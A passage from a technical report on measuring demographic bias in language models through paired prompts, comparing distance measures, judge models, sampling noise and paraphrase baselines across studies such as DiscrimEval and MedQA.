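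The reversed factual answers are the most convincing evidence that a model can treat people too similarly. Low scores on the normative sets are weaker evidence, because someone who opposes affirmative action would answer "no additional effort" every time and score zero on DiffAware. Wang and colleagues accept this and invite users to pick the sets whose values they share. Their questions also name both groups at once, which tests whether a model can identify a difference between them, but it takes a paired test, with one group per prompt, to show whether its answers reflect that difference.

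### Invariant, dependent and agnostic pairs

Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, needed to sort pairs of prompts for their training experiments. They made 2,582 pairs using prompts from three public collections of user requests and medical conversations and from a database of public figures. The prompts differ in race (Black or white) in 1,636 pairs and in gender (female or male) in the other 946. Each pair has one of three labels.

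| Label | What good answers do | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user | 1,737 |
| Dependent | Differ where the attribute matters | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Match or differ, since both are reasonable | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

A pair is *dependent* if one version is factually impossible, if the answers must list different people, if the attribute changes a medical or other risk assessment, or if the request concerns a resource that differs between groups. One language model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the pairs, and another, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked that they made sense and labelled them under a fixed policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts. The policy treats positively framed requests as *invariant* by default, allows the dependent label only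 if the labeller can name the content that should differ, and marks unclear cases as *agnostic*.

The paper states that this scheme "encodes contestable normative claims" about when demographic context should change a response. The researchers plan to release the pairs but not their scoring guides, to avoid presenting their judgments as ground truth. One of their invariant pairs contains the same question about how to reach a long-term savings goal, once for a white person and once for a Black person. If a model told only the Black saver about the National Urban League's financial programmes, it would break the rule that both should get the same advice. But the saver might find the suggestion useful, and the same policy could have made the pair dependent if the request had been for such programmes.

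Human experts disagree about such cases too. Pfohl and colleagues asked reviewers to judge about 300 pairs of medical questions that differed in a detail of identity or context. The health equity specialists said more often than the physicians that the ideal answers should differ, and agreement among reviewers was modest on one statistical measure and poor on another. When reviewers thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the model's answers differed. Otherwise, the bias they reported had no clear relation to how similar the model's answers were. The size of the difference between two answers is therefore little evidence of bias unless someone has first decided that the answers should match.

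Even if a model is trained to assign the labels, someone still has to decide when the two answers should be the same. *DART* (2026) describes a method that gives a teacher model a prompt and the correct label, then asks it for a short analysis consistent with that label. Because the analysis is written to fit the label, it can't count as independent evidence that the label is correct.

### Whether sameness should be the default

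A strict default of sameness is practical because it needs no judgment about individual pairs and anyone can check whether a model complies, whereas exceptions can let a model act on stereotypes. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, asked 491 people in the United States whether automatic reply suggestions should adapt to cues such as names, dialect and writing style. Those who opposed adapting often warned of false assumptions, such as wrongly guessing a person's background or pronouns from their name. Some found even correct guesses invasive. Wang and colleagues, who criticize the default, acknowledge that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination.

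The main argument against expecting identical answers by default is that they can be wrong or harmful, as with cervical screening and the sentence "That's so gay". A model can also pass the test by giving everyone the same vague reply. Wang and colleagues add that ignoring race hides the effects of past discrimination, so people blame a disadvantaged group for the results of unfair starting points. Some participants in Lucy and colleagues' study thought replies should respect cultural differences and social norms, but they disagreed about what those norms were. Participants were more willing to let replies adapt to writing style than to names, and they disagreed about dialect.

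These arguments apply to different tasks. When a model helps decide who gets a loan or a job, people are competing under rules that are supposed to ignore race and sex, and a mistaken exception deprives someone of money or work. Giving the same answer is the better default there, and anyone who wants an exception should have to justify it. When a model gives information or advice, the person asking is worse off if it leaves out something relevant, so the case for a strict default is much weaker. Affirmative action is a hard case because it affects who gets jobs, and people disagree about whether fairness requires an exception.

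### What the choice of pairs does to a bound

The violation rate that a certificate bounds depends on which pairs the tester includes. Suppose, for illustration, that a model changes its answer on 2 percent of the invariant pairs in the Meta dataset, 20 percent of the agnostic pairs and 60 percent of the dependent pairs. Its violation rate would be 2 percent if the tester included only the invariant pairs, and higher if the tester added the others.

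| Pairs that the tester requires to match | Number of pairs | Changed answers | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant only | 1,737 | 35 | 2.0% |
| Invariant and agnostic | 2,203 | 128 | 5.8% |
| All | 2,582 | 355 | 13.8% |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. Testing more pairs would make each rate more precise but would not determine which row to use.

Mistaken labels also weaken a bound. Suppose a certificate shows that the violation rate is at most $b$ on the pairs the tester included, but the tester wrongly left out a share $e$ of all the pairs that should have matched. The model might fail on every pair left out, so its violation rate on all the pairs that should have matched could be as high as

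$$(1 - e)\,b + e$$

If $b$ is 1 percent and $e$ is 10 percent, the limit rises to 10.9 percent. A worst-case bound has the same weakness, because it does not cover a loan application that someone has wrongly labelled as dependent.

The opposite mistake makes a good model score worse. If the tester requires matching answers about cervical screening, giving women the right advice counts as a violation, and the developer can lower the measured violation rate by making the advice worse. A developer who assigns the labels after seeing the results could also lower the rate by labeling the failures as dependent. Testers can prevent this by fixing and publishing the labels before they run the model, and they can report the rate with and without the disputed pairs, as in the table.

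## How the difference between two answers is measured

After deciding that two answers should match, a tester needs a number for how far apart they are. For a yes-or-no decision, the number can come from the decision itself or from the probabilities behind it. For a page of advice, the tester has to choose which features of the text to compare. The result can depend heavily on the measure. When Parziale and colleagues applied two measures to the same GPT-4o mini answers, one flagged 75 percent of the pairs and the other at most 6 percent.

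### Measures for yes-or-no answers

Suppose that changing the name on a loan application lowers a model's probability of answering "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The most likely answer is still "yes", so at temperature zero this pair adds nothing to the flip rate.

The gap in *log-odds* does register the change. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds of a "yes" fall from 19 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1, so the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.73, a gap of −1.21.

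Other measures compare the full set of probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. If these are $P$ for one prompt and $Q$ for the other, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It measures, in bits, how poorly $Q$ predicts answers drawn from $P$. In the loan case it is 0.073 bits in one direction and 0.101 in the other, so the tester has to choose which prompt is the reference. It is also infinite if $Q$ gives no probability to an answer that $P$ allows. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids both problems by comparing $P$ and $Q$ with their average, $M$:

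$$D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

It runs from 0 bits for identical probabilities to 1 bit for answers that never overlap. Here it is 0.021 bits.

These measures can rank the same changes in different orders:

| Change in P(yes) | Does the likeliest answer flip? | Gap in log-odds | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
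| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | −1.21 | 0.021 bits |
| 0.55 to 0.45 | Yes | −0.40 | 0.007 bits |
| 0.9999 to 0.999 | No | −2.30 | 0.0003 bits |

The drop from 0.9999 to 0.999 has the largest gap in log-odds because it makes a refusal ten times as likely, yet it would lead to only 9 more refusals per 10,000 applicants. The best measure depends on how the lender uses the model. If the lender's software always takes the most likely answer, only the drop from 0.55 to 0.45 changes anyone's result. If it ranks applicants by their probability of a "yes", even the smallest change could move someone down the list.

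### Direction, averages and violations

Neither divergence shows which group the model favours. A *signed* measure, such as the gap in log-odds, keeps the direction of each difference, while an *unsigned* measure keeps only its size. Averaging the differences across pairs loses more information. In the invented results below, each model answers 100 pairs, and a violation is a change in P(yes) of more than 0.10.

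| Effect of the changed name on P(yes) | Average signed gap | Average unsigned gap | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.02 in every pair | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Falls by 0.50 in 4 pairs | −0.02 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Falls by 0.50 in 10 pairs and rises by 0.50 in 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 20% |

The signed and unsigned averages can both be the same for a model that slightly disadvantages everyone with the changed name and one that badly disadvantages a few of them. A signed average is still the natural way to look for a consistent preference, partly because random differences tend to cancel out. In an unsigned average they add up, so a model that isn't sensitive to names will appear to be if the tester estimates its probabilities from a few samples.

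The violation rate reflects the badly affected pairs, but it depends on the tolerance. If the tester allowed a change of only 0.01, the violation rate of the model that lowers every probability by 0.02 would rise from 0 to 100 percent. A certificate that bounds the violation rate therefore means little unless it also states the measure and the tolerance.

### DiscrimEval

DiscrimEval, the set of decisions that covers both loans and dating, measures the difference between two answers as a signed gap in log-odds. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, 2023) built it by having a language model propose 96 decisions and write a prompt template for each. They kept 70 templates, all worded so that "yes" was the good outcome for the person concerned. Filling each one with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races gave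 9,450 prompts. In a second version, a name conveyed race and gender.

The researchers converted the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" to log-odds, then estimated how much each attribute shifted the log-odds relative to those for a 60-year-old white man. A shift of +1 would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.73. They preferred log-odds to probabilities because a model that already says "yes" 95 percent of the time can raise that figure by at most 5 percentage points for anyone it favours.

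Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups, and disfavoured people over 60. Names had much smaller effects than explicit statements, and the effect of Black names was not statistically significant. The preferences kept the same direction when the researchers rewrote the prompts in other styles, though emotional wording made them larger. Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal, or an instruction to ignore demographic details, reduced the average score to about 0.15. The decisions otherwise changed little, and the new ones had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old.

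Most of this evidence concerns one old model and paragraph-long descriptions of people, so the method remains more useful than the findings. The scores also don't measure how much the answers would have changed after an edit unrelated to age, race or gender.

### Measures for free text

A *sentiment* score rates how positive the wording of a text is, and a *regard* score rates how favourably the text portrays a person or group. The sentence "Maria cheerfully cleaned the offices that her husband managed" has positive sentiment but gives Maria the lower status, which a regard score might detect. Neither score measures the substance of advice. If a model tells one saver to buy shares and another to keep cash, in equally warm and respectful language, both answers get the same score. Demir and colleagues add that scoring each text on its own mixes bias in the answer with the name's effect on the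 score, since the scoring software may also react to a name such as "Lakisha".

The Jensen-Shannon divergence also works for longer answers. Demir and colleagues use it in one of their training methods. At each token of an answer, they compare the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, given the same preceding text, and then average over the answer. They note that this penalizes harmless differences in names and pronouns. It can also give a serious difference very little weight. If the probabilities differ at only one token of a 100-token answer, the average is at most 0.01 bits, whether that token is the name in a greeting or the choice between "should" and "shouldn't".

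Parziale and colleagues compare whole answers, using a testing framework called CAFFE. They reduced each of 1,508 pairs of sentences about stereotypes to a topic and two groups. GPT-4o mini then turned these into pairs of prompts, such as one about how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men and another about how it affects those of straight men. Before running a test, the tester records the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and the lowest acceptable similarity between the answers. A pair fails if its answers are less similar than that.

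The researchers tried three measures of similarity on 10,858 pairs, with a threshold of 0.9. Latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by which words tend to occur together, failed 75 percent of the pairs for GPT-4o mini, 89 percent for Mistral-7B and 93 percent for Llama-2-7B. A measure based on BERT, an older language model that turns texts into lists of numbers, failed at most 6.3 percent for GPT-4o mini. The researchers chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most pairs.

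That reason depends on the flagged pairs being unfair, and the experiment had no independent judgment of which ones were. The researchers also report no comparison with two answers to the same prompt, which would show how much the similarity varies by chance. Many of the questions are about the group itself, so a good answer about gay men should differ from one about straight men. The failure rate also depends on the threshold. In a later experiment, GPT-4o mini failed 71 percent of question-answering pairs at a threshold of 0.9. The median similarity was 0.825, so fewer than half would have failed at 0.7, the threshold in the paper's worked example.

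Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in meaning is not always a fairness fault, and they leave the tester to decide when it is. The failure rates they report are better evidence of how sensitive latent semantic analysis is than of how unfair the models are. Writing down the context and the threshold in advance is useful whichever measure a tester chooses.

### A model as the judge

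Another language model can read both answers and assess their content. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, used the company's GPT-4o to study fairness toward the person using a chatbot, rather than toward people the chatbot assesses. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and had access to it in about 15 percent of chats. The researchers used six models to generate new answers to 1.1 million real first messages, changing only the user's name.

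The judge received the message and two answers, without the names. It had to decide whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. One user had asked for "ECE" projects, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model answers about education half the time and engineering the other half, regardless of the user's gender. By chance, about a quarter of the pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man, which looks like a stereotype, and another quarter will do the reverse.

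Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the reverse rate from the forward rate, which gives zero here. If the model instead picks education 60 percent of the time for women and 40 percent for men, the forward rate is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the reverse rate is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the net rate is 0.20. This equals the difference between the two groups' chances of getting education projects.

On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent for every model. Rates were higher on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded 2 percent when writing stories, while the other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. On selected tasks, the rates for four models were roughly 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, than after it. The quality of answers did not differ significantly by gender or race.

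The overall rate is low partly because many requests, such as simple arithmetic, leave little room for a stereotype. The result for stories is therefore much more informative for someone who wants stories. The rate was also about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from instructions the user had written.

### Whether forced choices predict free text

A test that forces a model to choose between fixed answers is easy to score, but most people use chatbots to produce longer text. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of task for stereotypes about gender and occupation. It calls the contrived, fixed-answer tests "trick tests". One used sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asked whom the pronoun referred to. The researchers then replaced "he" with "she"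 and compared the probabilities of the correct answer. Another gave the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities that a male or a female word would come next.

For realistic use, the same models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, short profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. The researchers counted the male and female pronouns in texts about 40 occupations and computed three scores:

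- *Skew* is the signed average of the male share minus the female share.
- *Neutrality* is the same average without the signs.
- The *stereotype* score is how much more often the gender fits the stereotype for the occupation than goes against it.

If a model makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman, in equal numbers, its skew is 0 but its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 1.

Among three sizes of Llama-2, the middle one showed the least bias on all the trick tests. In nine realistic comparisons, using three scores on each of three writing tasks, it showed the least bias only twice, about as often as a model picked at random would. Tests of four Google models gave similar results. Results also differed between the writing tasks, so a test based on bedtime stories may not predict how a model describes product users.

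The study tested only seven models, all now old, which is too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Its unsigned score is also noisy, because a perfectly balanced model that wrote 30 stories per occupation would score about 0.14 for neutrality instead of 0. The trick tests weren't strictly multiple choice, because the researchers read the probabilities of words. Only the pronoun test used counterfactual pairs.

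There are good reasons to expect forced-choice tests and free-text tests to give different results. A question about who "she" is draws attention to gender, and a model may have learned to handle such questions carefully. In a story, the model picks a name for the hero in passing, and the later pronouns follow from it. Free text can also differ in tone or in what it assumes about the reader, which a "yes" or "no" can't record. A forced choice is still the right test when it matches the actual use, as when a company's software asks for a "yes" or "no" on each applicant.

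### Errors by the judge

A judge model can have the same fault as the model it is testing. Eloundou and colleagues at first told GPT-4o which answer had gone to which group, and it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often gave the same verdict after they swapped the groups, which is a contradiction. Hiding the groups reduced the problem, but this works only if the answers don't reveal them. They therefore filtered out the small fraction of prompts and answers that implied a gender or race, which may have removed some of the clearest stereotypes.

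They then compared the judge's ratings with those of human raters. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, but 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. The study's results on race are therefore much less certain than those on gender. Other judges generally did no better, although Llama-3.1-405B reached 0.69 for Hispanic and White names.

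Reward models, which score answers during training, have a related problem. They learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which people preferred one. In the usual method, the predicted probability that people prefer answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Adding 0.3 to every score for one prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so training does not correct it. But if that prompt mentions a man and its counterpart mentions a woman, identical answers to the two prompts will appear to differ by 0.3. Demir and colleagues found an effect of this kind in the Skywork reward model, which scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male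 person.

To correct this, the researchers score both answers under the same prompt. Fixed rules change the demographic words in the man's answer, such as "he" to "she", and the reward model scores it and the woman's answer under the woman's prompt. The researchers then do the same in the other direction. Any bonus attached to a prompt now applies to both answers and cancels out. Because a reward score measures quality, the method would still miss the difference between two equally good answers that recommend different investments.

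Judges can also disagree about what counts as equal treatment. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 and Claude graded the same answers. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even though one answer, while neutral in tone, did not engage with the request. Such mistakes change the number of violations counted and any bound calculated from it.

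### What developers report

Developers publish safety reports on new models, called system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has a chapter on bias that is less than a page long and lists one test, First-Person Fairness. None of the first ten chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about bias, but OpenAI may still be running the test and could report a result under another heading.

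Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists three evaluations under "bias and integrity": political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced the even-handedness evaluation, which covers how a model treats opposing political views, not people of different races or genders.

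## Separating the attribute from sensitivity to any edit

Two answers can differ for reasons other than the protected attribute. Random sampling may have produced a different token, or a wording change unrelated to race or gender may have altered the answer. Before concluding that the attribute caused the difference, a tester needs to know how much the answers would vary when the attribute stays the same.

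### Noise from sampling

In the earlier loan example, changing the name lowers the probability of a "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. If the tester samples one answer to each prompt, the two answers disagree with probability

$$0.95 \times 0.15 + 0.05 \times 0.85 = 0.185$$

Over many such pairs, the tester would report a flip rate of 18.5 percent, although the new name reduces approvals by only 10 per 100 applicants. Two answers to the original prompt already disagree 9.5 percent of the time.

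Subtracting 9.5 from 18.5 gives 9 points, which looks about right, but only by luck. Two answers to the second prompt disagree 25.5 percent of the time, so a tester who subtracted that rate would get −7 points. A fairer comparison subtracts the average of the two rates, 17.5 percent, which leaves 1 point. For any two probabilities $p$ and $q$,

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

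The excess is the square of the real gap. A gap of 10 points produces an excess of 1 point, and a gap of 2 points produces an excess of 0.04 points, which almost no test could detect. Averaging the signed gap, or reading the model's probabilities, avoids this problem.

### Sharing the random draws

Another remedy is to use the same random numbers for both answers. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is below the model's probability of "yes". With one draw for both loan prompts, a number below 0.85 gives two approvals and a number above 0.95 gives two refusals. The answers differ only when the number falls in between, which happens 10 percent of the time and always disadvantages the applicant with the new name.

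*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a full vocabulary. The software adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Two runs that share these numbers tend to pick the same token when their probabilities are similar. Each answer on its own is as random as before, so the average gap stays the same, but the estimate of it becomes more precise. In the loan example, the variance of the difference between two answers falls from 0.175 to 0.09, so the tester needs about half as many samples.

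The researchers used the method to compare different models on the same prompts. It needed up to 75 percent fewer samples when the models were similar but gave almost no benefit when they were very different. The mathematics is the same for one model with two prompts. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies a single-model version to bias detection. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to infer random numbers that could have produced an existing text and reuse them after changing the model.

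Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that when only two answers are possible, a tester can use the probabilities directly. Coupled sampling is therefore more useful for longer answers. It does not remove the other source of noise, because a model that reacts to any change of wording will still react when the random numbers are the same.

### A swap also changes the wording

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that even a one-word swap changes more than the attribute. Replacing "male" with "female" changes the patient's stated sex, but it also changes the input's wording, and the two words have different associations and tend to appear in different contexts.

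Researchers in causal inference call such a change a *compound treatment*. "The effect of gender" has a single value only if every way of conveying gender produces the same result, a condition called *treatment variation irrelevance*. When the condition fails, researchers usually specify the treatment more narrowly, try many versions and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect over the versions.

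Yang and colleagues adapt the last of these to test whether a swap changes the output more than a harmless edit of the same size does. They acknowledge that the result applies to the wordings tested, not to gender itself.

### The matched paraphrase

Their main baseline edit is a paraphrase. For each prompt, they counted the share of tokens that the swap had changed, then gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to reword the original so that the share changed was within half a percentage point of that. In one 58-token medical question, the gender swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache".

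The size of an edit affects how many decisions it reverses. On 100 medical cases, Llama-3.1-8B decided whether each patient could manage at home. Paraphrases that changed 5 percent of the tokens reversed 6 percent of its decisions, and those that changed 60 percent reversed 14 percent. A swap that changes 3 percent of the tokens would therefore look harmless if compared with a paraphrase that changes 20 percent.

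The researchers then compare the two edits case by case. If $x$ is the original prompt, they calculate

$$\Delta = d(x, x_{\text{swap}}) - d(x, x_{\text{paraphrase}})$$

where $d$ is the distance between the model's answers to two prompts, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average of $\Delta$ is above zero. Working within each case helps because some cases are so close that almost any edit changes the answer. For flip rates, which have no value for a single case, they redraw the set of cases at random 1,000 times and count how often the swap still has the higher rate.

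To check that the method could detect an effect, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The swap reversed 87 percent of the smaller Llama model's answers and 96 percent of the larger one's, far more than the paraphrases did. As a negative control, they kept the question but made the patient one year older. For the smaller model, four of five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant, with a p-value of 0.046.

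The positive control is an easy test that only a model with very poor reading comprehension would fail. A simulation with effects of known size is more informative. In that simulation, measures based on probabilities could detect moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed.

### What the comparison changed

Yang and colleagues applied the method to several existing tests.

| Test | Models | Raw effect | Against matched paraphrases |
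|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | Gender swap changes 14.9% of answers | Paraphrases change 14.1%; not significant |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | Gender swap changes 7.4% of answers | Paraphrases change 6.0%; significant |
| Medical triage (MedPerturb) | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Varies by edit | 5 of 120 tests significant, none for gender |
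| Decisions about people (DiscrimEval) | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Up to +1.00 log-odds | 0 of 14 contrasts significant |
| Professor or nurse (Bias in Bios) | Qwen3, 8B and 32B | About −0.5 log-odds | Significant |

For MedQA, the study used 919 questions in which the patient's gender had no clinical relevance. The emphasized result is for the smaller model, where a tester without a baseline would have reported that gender changed about one diagnosis in seven. The larger model was more stable under both edits, but the gender edit still had a slightly larger effect than the baseline edit, and the difference was significant (p = 0.038 for the flip rate and p = 0.016 for the Jensen-Shannon divergence). So the study doesn't show that gender effects disappear once a tester adds a baseline.

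An earlier study of MedPerturb concluded that gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated it on 100 cases, running 120 tests across three triage questions, four kinds of edit, two models and five measures. The five significant results all came from adding expressive language, such as exclamations and "really", and only on the smaller model. The evidence is narrower than the total of 120 implies, because the tests cover only 24 comparisons, each assessed with five measures. The significant results come from two of those comparisons.

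They also replicated a study of pain treatment that had found racial disparities in GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. Five of the 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant, and in three of those the model refused treatment to Asian men more often. In four of the five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This casts doubt on race as the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the two effects could still differ in size or direction.

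Bias in Bios is a collection of professional biographies. The researchers took equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so gender gave no clue to the right answer, and asked the model which profession each person had. This time they measured direction, with the equation

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the log-odds of "professor" after the swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase, $d_i$ is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. If rewriting a biography lowered the log-odds equally for both kinds of swap, that effect would cancel out of $\beta$. The estimates of $\beta$ were −0.52 for the smaller model and −0.49 for the larger one, which means that making a person female reduced the odds of "professor" by about 40 percent.

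Few answers changed, because the models were usually very confident. The swap changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did, a difference of about 30 of the 4,472 biographies. The shift would therefore matter mainly if a company ranked candidates by probability.

### Repeating the same prompt

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reached a more worrying conclusion with a different baseline. The researchers tested 18 models that grade call-centre workers by answering questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" They altered 3,000 real transcripts along 13 dimensions and compared the flip rates with those from running the unchanged prompt several times.

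| Model | Flip rate after edits | Flip rate for repeated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.41% | 1.33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% |

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues infer that the models respond systematically to the edits and that these effects are fairness violations. The first inference is reasonable for the two Claude models, though most of DeepSeek-R1's changes could be sampling noise. The second goes too far because repeating a prompt measures only how much the answers vary without any edit, so it can't show whether a harmless edit would also change them. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same answer every time a prompt was repeated, but a paraphrase might still have changed many of its answers.

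The flip rates in the table are also averages over all 13 dimensions, most of which are not protected attributes. The unprotected ones include the worker's politeness, the customer's status and notes from earlier coaching, which had the largest effect. For gender alone, the average flip rate across the models was 6.78 percent.

Changing a name to suggest another ethnicity reversed 6.02 percent of the judgments, and adding cultural or linguistic cues, such as a few Spanish words, raised this to 9.71 percent. The researchers attribute the increase to implicit bias. But the second edit also changed more of the text, and larger edits tend to reverse more answers even when they are harmless. A paraphrase matched to each version would help separate the two explanations.

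Yang and colleagues compared their 24 medical triage results with repeated answers to the unchanged prompt, and 14 exceeded the noise, including two for gender swaps on the larger model. Only two of those 14 also exceeded the effect of a matched paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to two. Still, a difference that exceeds sampling noise may well reflect the model's sensitivity to wording.

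### Labels that people rarely write

Matching the number of changed tokens doesn't make two edits equally ordinary. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) studied templates that state a person's race outright, such as "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". They filled in each group's name and had models classify the sentences as positive, neutral or negative.

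Many of the models wrongly classified sentences about White people as negative more often than sentences about most other groups. The error rate was often similar to that for sentences about African Americans. The largest gap in this error rate between any two racial groups varied widely by model, averaging 20.7 points for Llama-2-13B and 2.0 points for the newer Llama-3-8B.

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are prejudiced against White people. They suspect an effect of *markedness*, writers' habit of mentioning a characteristic only when it differs from what they expect readers to assume. American writers have often written "Black president" but just "president" for a White one, so "White president" is an unusual phrase that a model may handle badly. The researchers have not tested this hypothesis directly. Another possibility is that "White" appears as an explicit label mostly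 in writing about racial conflict, which would give it negative associations.

Either explanation could affect DiscrimEval. If the label "white" lowers the reference man's score, every other racial group will appear to be favoured. Markedness would explain why Claude 2.0 appeared to favour all the non-white groups and why names had much smaller effects, but training that made the model avoid disadvantaging minorities would also explain both results.

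A paraphrase that replaces "somewhat" with "fairly" doesn't control for the effect of an unusual label, because both words are common. A tester could add a version that doesn't mention race. If "Black" raised the score above that version's score, the oddness of "white" could not be the whole explanation. Another useful control would be a label that is equally rare but irrelevant to the decision. Kohankhaki and colleagues prefer to take people's group from records or self-identification instead of inserting labels. This makes the text more natural, but the tester no longer has two otherwise identical prompts.

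### Whether a paraphrase-sized effect can be discrimination

Yang and colleagues write that a null result means they could not distinguish the swap from the baseline, which doesn't necessarily mean that the swap had no effect. (In an appendix, they do call their gender results "strong evidence" of general sensitivity to prompts.) A company might go further and argue that its model doesn't discriminate because changing names alters 10 percent of its decisions and a paraphrase also alters 10 percent. That argument has several weaknesses.

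A paraphrase may change the meaning of a case. "Fairly intense" pain could be worse than "somewhat intense" pain, and a doctor might reasonably respond to the difference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a medical case can shift its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. The baseline then includes changes that ought to affect the answer, which makes a gender effect too easy to miss. A company could choose clumsy paraphrases to make its model look fairer. Human reviewers can check a sample of the paraphrases without knowing how the model responded.

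Small samples are another reason for caution. In the MedQA test of the smaller model, the gender swap changed 0.8 percentage points more answers than the paraphrases did, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 2.5 points. An excess of 3 points, or 28 of the 919 patients, would still be consistent with the data. The uncertainty is greater with only 100 cases, as in MedPerturb. If paraphrases changed 5 percent of the answers and gender swaps independently changed 10 percent, a comparison of flip rates at the study's corrected significance level would detect the difference only about one time in ten. The measures based on probabilities are more sensitive, but they can also miss an effect in a small sample.

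A company that wants to show that names matter no more than paraphrases should therefore decide in advance how much larger the effect of changing names can acceptably be. It then needs to test enough cases to show that the true difference is probably smaller than that. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, since that could happen just because the company tested very few cases.

The argument also ignores direction. In these invented results, both edits change 100 of 1,000 hiring decisions:

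| Edit | "Yes" becomes "no" | "No" becomes "yes" | Flip rate | Net loss of interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 50 | 50 | 10% | 0 |
| White name replaced with Black name | 90 | 10 | 10% | 80 |

The flip rates are the same, although applicants get 80 fewer interviews under the new name. In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, 953 of the 1,396 GPT-3.5-turbo decisions that changed favoured the White name. If each change had been equally likely to favour either name, the expected number would have been 698, with a standard deviation of about 19. The pairs shared names and job postings, so the true uncertainty is larger, but the imbalance is hard to attribute to random sensitivity.

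This is a particular problem for the DiscrimEval result. The researchers tested whether describing someone as Black, for example, changed the answer more than a paraphrase did, ignoring the direction of the change. On the larger Llama model, all four racial contrasts shifted the average in favour of the non-white group, by 0.69 to 1.00 log-odds. A paraphrase could move individual answers just as far, some up and some down, and still have an average effect near zero. The finding of 0 out of 14 therefore doesn't show whether the model has a consistent preference. The average shifts don't establish one either, because each contrast used only 70 scenarios and the label "white" may explain part of the shift.

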